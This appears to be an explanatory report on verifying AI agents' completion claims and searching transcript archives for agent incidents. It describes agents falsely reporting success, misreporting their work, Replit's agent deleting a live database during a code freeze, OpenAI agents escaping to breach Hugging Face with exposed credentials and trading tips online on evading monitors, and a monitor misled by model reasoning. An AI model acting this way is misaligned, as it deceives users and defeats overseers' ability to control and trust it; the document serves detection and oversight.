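Another experiment took away a tool that the agent still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, without changing the state of the task. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent. The experiment made both changes together, so it doesn't show the effect of either one alone. The increase is still a warning for systems in which several agents share a job. If the airline's booking agent passes the refund to a payments agent, it may report "completed" when only its own part is done. The harness should have one status for the agent's part and another for the whole job, and it should set the second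 only from the ledger.

### Claims of success without any progress

Some agents complete part of a task and misreport the rest, such as by making a cancellation and then announcing a refund they never issued. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that many false claims come from agents that have achieved nothing. Its embodied agents move through simulated houses and see only what a camera at their position would show. A typical task is to find a lamp and turn it on. The agent isn't told whether an action worked, and it has to end each episode with a report such as "success", "fail", "on" or "open".

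Chen and colleagues compare the agent's report with the true state of the house and score the two separately. Across 1,000 episodes, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal about equally often (40.4 and 39.9 per cent). But Doubao both achieved the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1 per cent of episodes, while InternVL did so in only 17.4 per cent. InternVL often kept wandering after it reached the goal, and in 201 of those 399 episodes it used up its steps without making a report. A test that recorded only overall success would not distinguish these 201 episodes from ones in which the agent never reached the goal.

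Other models had the opposite fault. Claude Sonnet 4 falsely reported success in 69.9 per cent of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0 per cent. Chen and colleagues then measured how much of the task each agent had done when it made these false reports. In the ten models they examined closely, 65 to 88 per cent of the reports came at zero progress, meaning the agent had not moved closer to its target or changed any relevant object. False reports from agents that had almost finished were rare or absent.

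For most of the cases, this makes it unlikely that the agent had nearly finished and overlooked a last detail. The agent may instead have misjudged what it saw, or it may have used "success" as a default way to end the episode. Chen and colleagues say that these two explanations can't be distinguished from behaviour alone. The cases don't establish deception either, since nothing shows that the agents had recognised the true state.

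Chen and colleagues also gave the agents signals when an object was too far away to use or something blocked their path. Neither signal indicated whether the task was complete. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points, and more episodes ended without a report. Developers trying to reduce false success should count all three outcomes, because an agent can make fewer false reports just by reporting less often.

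The study used simulated houses and withheld the confirmations that software agents usually receive, so its percentages won't apply to an airline's help desk. Requiring agents to end with a report may have caused some of the false reports.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a programming agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. He recovered the data manually.

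Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Lemkin recovered the data, which contradicts what the agent told him about the rollback. But the recovery doesn't show that the agent knew its statement was false, and Lemkin thought it had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options.

Many accounts went further. Gil, reporting for Gizmodo, attributes the words "rogue" and "deceptive" to Lemkin's posts. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes fabricated data that covered up the error. The entry is a poor basis for a claim about the agent's intentions, because the OECD marks the summary as AI-generated and the entry's mention of permanent data loss conflicts with Fortune's account of the recovery.

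Tom's Hardware reports that the agent, when pressed, wrote that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". This confession isn't conclusive, because the model wrote it after the event in reply to an angry user and may have produced what such a user would expect to read. The company's confirmation is better evidence of the deletion.

To show that the agent lied about the rollback, an investigator would need the transcript from before its answer. If the agent had read Replit's instructions for restoring a database or listed the available backups, its statement would look much more like deception. If it had never looked, it would have presented a guess as fact, a serious but different fault. Replit's remedies didn't depend on which of these happened. Masad announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent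 can only plan.

### Evidence of deliberate deception

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, drew on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the task or appear to have done so. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. Judging by their behaviour, the agents' typical motive was to get a task accepted.

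METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the cases behind this assessment and later additions, 44 in all by June 2026. METR scores each case for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Deception includes lying to users, trying to discourage someone from investigating a falsehood, and erasing evidence. A false report of success with no sign of concealment would not count as deception.

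Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR found no incident in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents. This conclusion is reassuring only where someone applies such monitoring, and it predates OpenAI's July incident, after which METR found falsified tool calls in some of the transcripts.

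The catalogue can't show how often agents deceive people. METR selected 18 of the incidents because they seemed interesting, from more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it had judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model and its tests before release, and only three came from OpenAI. That difference may reflect what each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to score the incidents within each level of severity, and seven of them involved Opus 4.7 itself.

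System cards are also the main source on the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 finds "no new concerning alignment properties", but this judgement covers the model's overall behaviour and gives no rate of false completion claims. The blogger thezvi, discussing an earlier model's card in *Claude Opus 4.8*, writes that honesty improved considerably, especially when the model worked as an agent.

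*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, gives second-hand rates of dishonest summaries of programming work, citing a page of Anthropic's June system card. The rate is 4.6 per cent for the newer generation and 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the figures are right, the improvement is large. They aren't comparable with Advani's 45 per cent for the airline runs, which is a share of failures, whereas a rate of dishonest summaries depends on how many of the test's tasks went wrong and on what its graders counted as dishonest. At 4.6 per cent, a team that receives 200 such summaries a week would still get about nine dishonest ones.

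## Checking a completion claim before accepting it

An agent's statement that it has checked its own work is weak evidence that the work is done. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviews 45 failed attempts by one agent at a set of command-line tasks. The agent ended 35 of them with a report, and in all 35 reports it said it had verified every requirement. A harness therefore needs evidence from another source before it records "verified success".

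### Four checks, ordered by what they observe

| Check | What it observes | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment state | The ledger, database or files that the task should have changed | Someone has to write a rule for each type of task | Requirements that the rule omits or that leave no trace in the state |
| Independent party | The result, as a customer or another system encounters it | Their time, and often a delay | Anything they can't see or have no reason to look at |
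| Text classifier | Patterns of words or tool calls in the transcript | A set of labelled past runs, then about a millisecond per run | False claims that look like true ones, and unfamiliar types of task |
| Judge model | The transcript as a whole, read by a language model | A model call of several seconds per run | Events missing from the transcript, and claims it accepts because they sound confident |

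Reading the state and asking an independent party both test the result itself, while classifiers and judges are given only the transcript. If the payment service answered "ok" and then failed to pay, neither a classifier nor a judge could detect the failure.

### Reading the environment state

*Goal-Autopilot* (2026) describes a harness that marks a run "done" only after a series of executable state checks has passed, and otherwise ends it as stalled. The paper proves that no run can end in a false success if no check passes wrongly, the checks cover the whole goal, and the harness has no other way to mark a run "done". A check that wrongly fails does less harm because it can only stall a completed run.

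A developer can confirm that there are no other routes by reading the harness's code, but confirming that the checks work is harder. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official checks for 146 airline and banking tasks in tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani used. Each check was run on a correct solution, on a run that did nothing, and on near-misses that left out one step or changed one value slightly. On 89 tasks, the check gave the right answer every time. On 33 others, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught only 53 per cent of the near-misses on average.

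The remaining 24 tasks, all from the airline domain, require no change to the database. A run that does nothing therefore passes the database comparison, and on 23 of these tasks the official check tests nothing else. Similarly, if a customer isn't entitled to a refund, the airline's ledger is correct without one, but an agent that crashed on its first turn would leave the same ledger. These gaps also mean that some runs Advani counted as successes may have been failures.

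If a customer is owed $686, a rule that checks only whether a refund exists would accept a refund of $68.60, a payment to the wrong card, or two payments. The rule has to check the amount, card, booking and number of refunds. It also has to run where the agent can't change it. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100 per cent on three benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in a container the agent could modify.

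A state check can also give a misleading result if it runs too early. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after a test write happened to succeed before the fault returned. The benchmark's outcome checks rejected all 11 reports. Similarly, a refund can appear in a ledger and then bounce, so the airline should read the ledger again after the payment has had time to settle.

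Writing a separate rule for every task takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues had a programming agent write the checks from the task description and the starting state, without seeing a solution. The generated checks agreed fairly well with the official ones on tau2-bench, but on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions. A harness that relied on them would often send an agent back to work on a task it had already finished, which wastes turns and, if the task is a refund, risks paying it twice.

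### Asking someone who can see the result

In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can test the phone, false successes made up 3 per cent of failures, compared with almost half in the other two domains. Ambiguous closing messages don't explain the gap, because counting every ambiguous telecom failure as a false success would raise the share to only 21 per cent.

The telecom tasks and tools also differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that the customer's access to the phone caused the difference. A proper test would run the same repairs twice and let the customer try the connection in only one of the runs.

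The test should also count false claims the agent makes before the end of the run. An agent might check its work more carefully because the customer can contradict it, or it might make just as many false claims but keep working when the customer says the problem isn't fixed. Either would reduce false successes, but in the second case the agent would be no more reliable when it worked alone.

A customer can't reliably confirm a refund until the card statement arrives, and few customers would report being refunded twice. A supervisor could check sooner, but would need to open the ledger to add independent evidence. A supervisor who approves the case after reading only the agent's summary is relying on the same claim that needs checking.

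### What AUROC measures

Classifiers and judges can give each run a score for how suspicious it looks. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well those scores separate false successes from true ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true successes score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. They form six possible pairs, and the false success scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so an operator can't use it alone to predict how many alarms will be wrong.

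### Five judges against a word counter

Advani asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to judge whether the agent had completed the customer's task. Each model was tested with five prompt strategies. Three varied what the model saw: the full transcript, the transcript without the agent's last message, or only the customer's requests and the tool results. In the other two, the model applied a checklist or reviewed the run turn by turn. The highest AUROC was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5 without the last message. Advani also gave three of the models the full task specification, including the expected actions, but the best reached only 0.63.

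The classifiers were much simpler. They counted words and two-word phrases in the agent's closing message, gave more weight to the rarer ones, and learned from labelled runs which ones tend to accompany a false success. On tasks absent from the training data, a classifier built from decision trees reached 0.83 and a plain linear model reached 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better than either.

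Advani attributes this to the judges taking confident language as a sign of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs that ended in an admission of failure 0.27 to 0.36 points more likely to have failed than runs that ended in a claim of success, regardless of the true outcome. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the last message raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. The standard instructions also required only a one-line answer and no other text, so a judge without a separate reasoning phase had little room to work through a checklist.

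On AppWorld, the classifier used the sequence of calls to the apps and scored 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54. All the runs in this test had failed. In one group the agent had falsely reported success, and in the other it had reported failure. A perfect judge of completion would answer "no" for every run and score about 0.5, so 0.54 isn't evidence that the judges were bad at judging completion. The classifier's 0.95 shows that agents that admit failure make a different sequence of calls, often with repeated attempts to place an order. The test didn't measure how well either method separates false successes from true ones, which is what an operator needs to do.

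### Judges with a narrower question

Newer judges do better when they compare individual claims with the records. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected cases from real programming sessions in which a user challenged the agent's report and the agent admitted the problem. In one, the agent pushed a fix and wrote that the live system was "deployed and healthy", but the health check, though real, was of the previous version. They also found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of a separate sample of 435 reports.

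Yang and colleagues then tested two ways of using GPT-6 Astra to find such claims. When they only asked the model whether it could find any, it caught 60 per cent of them, and 79 per cent of its flags were correct. They also built a detector in which the same model identifies each checkable claim, compares it with the tool records, and looks for types of misreport they had already catalogued. The detector caught 87 per cent, and 91 per cent of its flags were correct. The gain must come from the procedure, since the model was the same.

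However, their annotators worked from the transcripts, whereas Advani's labels depend on the final state of a database. The 87 per cent measures how well a judge spots conflicts between a report and the records, and doesn't cover cases where the records themselves are wrong or incomplete.

Giving the judge less to read may also help. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, a fresh judge saw only the final images the agent had already received. It recognised 70 per cent of the false completion claims by Claude Code and 81 per cent of those by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The agents had therefore often received evidence of failure before they claimed success. A judge must also accept true claims, though, because one that rejected every claim would catch all the false ones.

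### Where a classifier stops working

Advani's classifier learns the vocabulary of its training domain. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, the linear model averaged only about 0.69. Adding 50 labelled examples of false success and 50 of honest failure from the new domain raised it to 0.79, and 100 of each raised it to 0.83. The decision trees got worse with the same examples, so the airline should test a retrained classifier before relying on it.

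Wording also changes as companies replace their models. A classifier trained on runs from 2024 reached 0.73 on newer runs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) reports a similar problem with searching transcripts for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search missed clear refusals that used different words, and the wording varied between generations of models.

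The tau2-bench result could be circular, because Advani used the closing message to label the false successes and then trained the classifier on the same message. When Advani trained on everything except that message, AUROC on a random split of the runs fell only from 0.934 to 0.924. However, only the false successes had to contain a claim of success, so performance might be lower in a queue where every run ends with one.

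A more capable agent might also learn to avoid the classifier's cues. In a small test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of 50 runs, turning an honest admission into a confident claim. The classifier rated 10 of the rewritten runs as false successes, which was correct because the new claims were false. Advani treats this result as a weakness, but the test provides little evidence about evasion. The risk is greatest if a developer rewards an agent for runs that the classifier doesn't flag. The agent could then learn to stop writing "successfully" while issuing no more refunds than before. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the classifier's scores out of training, and can watch for evasion by regularly comparing a random sample of unflagged runs with the ledger.

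### Corrupt success

An agent can refund the right card without checking who asked for the refund. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this a *corrupt success* in *Beyond Task Completion*. No run can be both a corrupt success and a false success, because the final state is right only in a corrupt success.

Cao and colleagues studied three agents on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They gave GPT-5 each transcript, the company's policy and the correct result, and asked it about specific faults. A successful run counted as corrupt if the agent broke or misstated the policy, misreported data, misdescribed its actions, ignored the customer's wishes, or left a question unanswered. Between 27 and 78 per cent of successes were corrupt, depending on the agent and the domain. In the airline domain, counting only successes with a clean procedure lowered GPT-5's success rate from 60 to 44 per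 cent, and Mistral-Large-3's from 40 to 9 per cent.

In one airline run, a customer with regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up her profile, which showed "regular", but described her as a Gold member in its summary when it transferred her to a human colleague. The benchmark recorded a success because the database was correctly unchanged, but the colleague might have paid compensation because of the summary. Another agent changed a booking correctly but told the customer that a flight leaving at 11 pm would leave at 5 pm.

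The headline range depends on a strict definition that disqualifies a run for an unanswered question just as it does for a forbidden cancellation. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 124. They did not measure how many corrupt runs it missed, and the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three agents it evaluated.

Software can check part of the procedure from the tool records, for instance whether an identity check came before a refund. If a step should leave a record in the database, that record should take precedence over the conversation. Zhang and colleagues describe a banking task in which the agent had to log that it had verified the customer. One generated check accepted a run with no such entry because the customer had given her date of birth in the chat. A stricter check looked for the entry and rejected the run.

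### Following 1,000 runs through a review queue

At the overall tau2-bench rates, about 825 of 1,000 runs succeed and 175 fail. Among the failures, about 62 are false successes, 76 are honest failures, and 37 have an ambiguous last message. The honest failures can go straight to staff, and someone has to read the ambiguous ones. That leaves 887 runs that might look finished, about 62 of which failed.

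Suppose the operator can't read the final state automatically and has people review the runs that the classifier ranks as most suspicious. Advani gives the classifier's *recall*, the share of false successes it catches, for three sizes of review budget:

| Share reviewed | Runs reviewed | Recall | False successes found | False successes missed | True successes reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
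| 5% | 44 | 51% | 32 | 30 | 12 |
| 10% | 89 | 72% | 45 | 17 | 44 |
| 20% | 177 | 89% | 55 | 7 | 122 |

Reviewing 89 runs at random would find about six false successes, so the ranking saves a lot of work. But the returns fall quickly. Going from 5 to 10 per cent takes 45 more reviews and finds 13 more false successes, while going from 10 to 20 per cent takes 88 more and finds 10. Even with the largest budget, seven in every thousand runs would leave a customer waiting for something the agent said it had done.

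These recall figures are probably optimistic for new tasks, because they correspond to an AUROC of about 0.94, which Advani measured on a random split where the same tasks could appear in both the training and test data. If the scores of true and false successes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.83 would mean finding about 28 of the 62, instead of 45, with 89 reviews.

Advani reports that the best judge had a recall of 13 per cent at the same 10 per cent budget, which would be eight of the 62. That figure understates how well the judge would do on the operator's queue, because almost half of the runs in its test were false successes. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of those runs could have caught only about 21 per cent of the false successes. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a judge with an AUROC of 0.64 would find about 13 of the 62 in the operator's queue.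 The classifier would still find more, but its advantage would be smaller than the four to eight times that Advani reports.

If an operator can read the final state, the software can compare all 887 runs with the ledger, so the operator doesn't need to choose which claims to check. People can then spend their time on the mismatches and on the procedure.

### A checklist for the $686 refund

Before the airline's harness accepts the claim that the agent has cancelled booking K7Q2ZD and refunded $686, it should go through these steps:

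1. **Take the terms from the booking system.** The amount, the card and the customer's right to a refund should come from there, because the agent's message may contain the same error as its actions.
2. **Read the payment ledger with a credential the agent doesn't hold.** There should be exactly one refund of $686 for this booking, to the original card. If there is none, the harness checks whether a payment is still pending before it lets the agent try again. If there are two, it stops the run and alerts staff.
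3. **Read the booking.** It should be cancelled, and the customer's other bookings should be unchanged.
4. **Check the order of the steps.** The tool records should show that the agent confirmed the customer's identity and agreement before it cancelled anything, and that someone approved the refund if it exceeded the agent's limit.
5. **Compare the final message with the records before sending it.** This covers the sum, the expected date and any statement about the airline's policy. A judge model can help here if it takes one claim at a time.
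6. **Use an honest status if the ledger is unavailable.** The harness records "claimed, not verified", puts the run in the review queue, and tells the customer that the airline is still confirming the refund.
7. **Read the ledger again once the payment should have settled.** The customer should also receive the payment service's own reference number, which their bank can trace.
8. **Test the check itself.** The airline should run it on a case where the agent did nothing, one with a refund of $68.60, one with two refunds, and one where the agent reached the correct result by an unusual route. It should reject the first three and accept the last.

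## Finding the relevant runs in a large archive

Once the airline knows that its agent announced a refund it never made, it has to find out how many other customers received the same false message so it can decide whom to repay and whether to switch the agent off. An archive may hold millions of transcripts, so software that is cheap to run has to do most of the searching and leave only a small share of them for careful reading.

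### From one bad run to the others

For false refunds, the search could have six steps:

1. **Define the behaviour.** The agent told a customer that it had refunded their money, and a week later the ledger contains no matching refund.
2. **List every place that holds transcripts.** These include the website, the staff console, test systems and the supplier of the payments agent. The model provider's usage records offer a check on the list. If they show 50,000 model calls in June and the archive contains 46,000, the airline is missing 4,000.
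3. **Run a broad, cheap filter.** It could flag every run that contains a refund call or any wording about money going back to a customer.
4. **Review what the filter flags.** Software compares each flagged run with the ledger, and a person or a judge model reads the doubtful ones.
5. **Test the filter on known cases.** These should include the $686 run and copies of it with different wording.
6. **Sample the runs that the filter did not flag.** If a reader finds a false refund among them, the filter or the definition needs to change.

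The filter should err on the side of flagging too much, because reviewers can discard correct refunds in the fourth step but never see false ones the filter missed.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic began its first search on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, the company had found three incidents across six runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so waiting for complaints would not have revealed them.

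Anthropic relied on an agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR. The set contained the fourth incident, in which the model had tried to abort its task. This incident happened in January, although Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April in July's disclosure.

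The second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as the first. Anthropic included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts). The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

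At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would need about 153,000 hours, or roughly 85 working years, and a minute is far too short to review a ten-hour run. At this scale, the second stage also has to use a model.

The first stage suited the behaviour Anthropic was looking for, because a run that reaches the real internet will usually contain an address. But an agent can also do harm in a run that contains no address. OpenAI's agents left messages for each other on an internal package server, and a transcript that covered only that step might contain no public address. The second search is therefore much weaker evidence about damage inside a company's own systems than about incidents on the internet.

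### Left out or misread

A search can fail because nobody examined the relevant transcript or because somebody examined it and misjudged it. Anthropic's July search failed because the relevant transcripts were not among those it searched, so a more capable reader would not have helped. The remedy is a more complete list of where transcripts are, checked against usage records or network logs.

Anthropic saw the second failure when it ran its existing offline monitor, a judge model followed by a second filter, on the first three incidents. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the activity as therefore allowed, so the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls, their results and the user's messages, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

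Removing the reasoning from every transcript would have made the monitor miss a different incident, the one involving the internal research model. With the reasoning included, the monitor would have caught that incident, but probably only because the model described the harm in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results in that transcript. An investigator could scan the transcripts both with and without the reasoning, and review any that either scan flags. This doubles the cost and adds false alarms, but at least one scan would have flagged each of these incidents.

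The investigator should also publish a count for each stage: transcripts known to exist, transcripts searched, transcripts flagged, and cases confirmed. A reader can then see whether a low number of confirmed cases reflects few incidents or a small search.

### Building and testing a scanner

Dubois and colleagues use *scanner* for any automated method of detecting a pattern in logs, from a text search to a judge model. In their worked example, models scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking exercises. After reading some transcripts, the researchers suspected that models were refusing the tasks and built a judge-model scanner with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal.

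Early versions of the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the instructions should state that the scanner's job is to grade and mark where the transcript begins and ends. Dubois and colleagues also advise developers to split long transcripts, because models tend to overlook material in the middle. A scanner should give its reasoning before its verdict and cite the passage it relies on, since scanners sometimes report content that isn't there.

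To validate a scanner, people label a set of transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's verdicts, and then compare their labels with those verdicts. The set should cover every category and include transcripts that the scanner did not flag. Without unflagged transcripts, the comparison can reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

In the worked example, a researcher labelled 400 samples, and the scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that are flagged). The review also turned up agents that had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. Dubois and colleagues widened the definition of indirect refusal to include them, then tested the scanner on the same validation set again. New transcripts would have been a stronger test of the revised definition, because the old ones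 had prompted the revision.

A scanner that scores well on a validation set can still perform poorly when relevant runs are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 99 per cent of relevant runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If 9.2 million transcripts contain seven relevant runs, it will probably catch all seven but also raise about 92,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 13,000 will be correct. Sorting through these flags takes several stages of review, and each stage could discard a real case.

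Rarity also makes it hard to collect examples for testing. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and labelling what it finds, or writing synthetic examples. In their example, they removed incomplete runs before the analysis. That makes sense when comparing models' scores, but it would be risky in an incident search because an agent may do its damage just before its run crashes or an operator stops it.

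Known incidents provide a further test. Anthropic's second search found all four, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). The four were also unusually alike, since the same outside partner had built all the evaluations, and Anthropic already knew what the incidents looked like.

OpenAI ran a similar test on its new live monitoring by replaying the recorded Hugging Face activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after that attack, so a new incident in September is better evidence. The system flagged a model in training within 15 minutes of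 it reaching the internet through a misconfigured DNS service (which translates web names into addresses).

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts contains the behaviour, and a reader examines *n* of them at random. The chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest share that is still plausible at the 95 per cent level is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

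(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, finding no hits in 3,000 transcripts puts the upper bound on the rate of missed cases at 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. That would be reassuring for a common fault, but Anthropic's second search left about 472 million transcripts unflagged, so a clean sample of 3,000 would be compatible with anything from no missed cases to about 472,000.

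The true number is probably far lower, but the sample can't show that. If the unflagged transcripts contained seven more runs as serious as the seven already known, a sample of 3,000 would have about a one in 22,000 chance of including any of them.

Reading more transcripts lowers the bound only slowly. To bring it down to 1,000 cases, readers would have to read about 1.4 million transcripts without finding a case. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than ten remained, they would have to read 122 million, about a quarter of the unflagged archive.

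These figures hold only if readers recognise every case. If they notice only 80 per cent of cases, the bound after 3,000 clean transcripts rises from 472,000 to about 590,000. The figures also don't cover transcripts that nobody collected, because the sample comes from the archive.

A sample is still worth reading because it can expose a bad filter. One hit in 3,000 would suggest roughly 157,000 missed cases, and the investigator would have to rebuild the filter before drawing any conclusion. The investigator can also concentrate the sample where harm is most likely. If 50,000 of the unflagged runs were hacking exercises, finding no hits in 3,000 transcripts from that group would suggest at most about 50 missed cases there. A sample of 3,000 spread over the whole archive would include almost none of those runs.

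### OpenAI's review of 50 petabytes

OpenAI is conducting a much larger search, and it now covers more kinds of behaviour. In late July, the company reported that an agent had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Such strategies can also cause harm that falls short of a break-in.

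OpenAI now looks for five kinds of activity: bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials, injecting queries or commands, reaching the internals of running software, and "agent spam" (posting material on other people's websites). By September 26, it had notified more than 100 organisations. This is the latest published count, from a September 30 update quoted in Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

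This is the number of organisations notified, not the number of incidents or break-ins. One organisation may have several incidents, and OpenAI sends a notice when in doubt, for example when it can't tell whether data was meant to be public. OpenAI says a notice does not mean an agent obtained private information or compromised a system. The number has grown partly because OpenAI has searched more of its records and partly because it now includes milder behaviour.

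The records total about 50 petabytes, and OpenAI is working back through them month by month. After a broad search, AI reviewers narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators examine each remaining case. The work uses about 7,000 GPUs and costs more than $500,000 a day. One month into the review, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, but it expected to find more cases.

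Some of the cases came from ordinary research. In June, agents accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. One of their tasks was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. A search limited to cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic's first search was, would have missed such runs. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a similar case, one of six that OpenAI published separately in September. A model looking up earnings in a Californian county used an exposed access key without permission, failed to get the figures, and made some up.

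The Australian cases also show how long it takes to notify the people affected in a review of this size. OpenAI found the first of them in mid-August and notified four agencies between September 10 and 24. It did not discover until September 29 that agents had accessed bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, counts that website as the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice.

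### Traces on public websites

Agents that use the internet leave records on other people's servers, which outsiders can search without access to a company's archive. In September, researchers reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, where they exchanged advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). A timeline by software developer Simon Willison dates the first posts to May 24 and about 13,000 of the edits to the week beginning June 16.

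Six independent investigations soon found more than ten further websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorised communication, according to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026). A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period covered by the original report. Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had collected exposed access keys and used them to take data from an FBI crime-statistics site.

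Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, keeps a public list of such findings called *Incident Investigations*. The list includes early agent activity and attempted hacking on urlquery.net, a public service for scanning web addresses, and aggressive attempts to get public data from US and Canadian government websites. In an entry from October 14, models from other developers, including MiniMax M3, GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.5, tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs. The volunteers did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

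Public traces can reveal activity by companies that have never searched their own archives, but they are weak evidence of who was responsible. Anyone can register an account with "OpenAI" in its name, and Transluce lists the model and operator as unknown in several entries. Outsiders also see only what a website keeps and publishes.

Their findings are most useful when a company compares them with its own archive, because the company's filter did not select them. Suppose OpenAI took 200 of the wiki accounts, found the runs behind 180 of them, and saw that its filter had flagged 162 of those runs. The 18 unflagged runs would show what the filter misses. The 20 accounts with no matching run would need a separate inquiry, since they could belong to someone else or come from transcripts missing from the archive.

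## Reconstructing an incident from incomplete transcripts

After finding the relevant runs, investigators have to work out which agent did what, and in what order, from an incomplete record. METR and Redwood Research did this for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on August 26. They had the transcripts of about 1,300 runs and a copy of the message board where the agents had exchanged tips, files and assignments. Both records were incomplete, but comparing them revealed some of what was missing from each.

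### Preserving the data

The board was part of Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package server, so its contents could change until OpenAI copied them on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the server, which would have made it fairly easy to delete or edit messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed anything important, because they had little reason to, and in the transcripts it read, agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages but never succeeded. But METR had no transcripts from July 19, so it couldn't rule out important changes. An earlier copy would have let investigators check the July 20 copy for changes.

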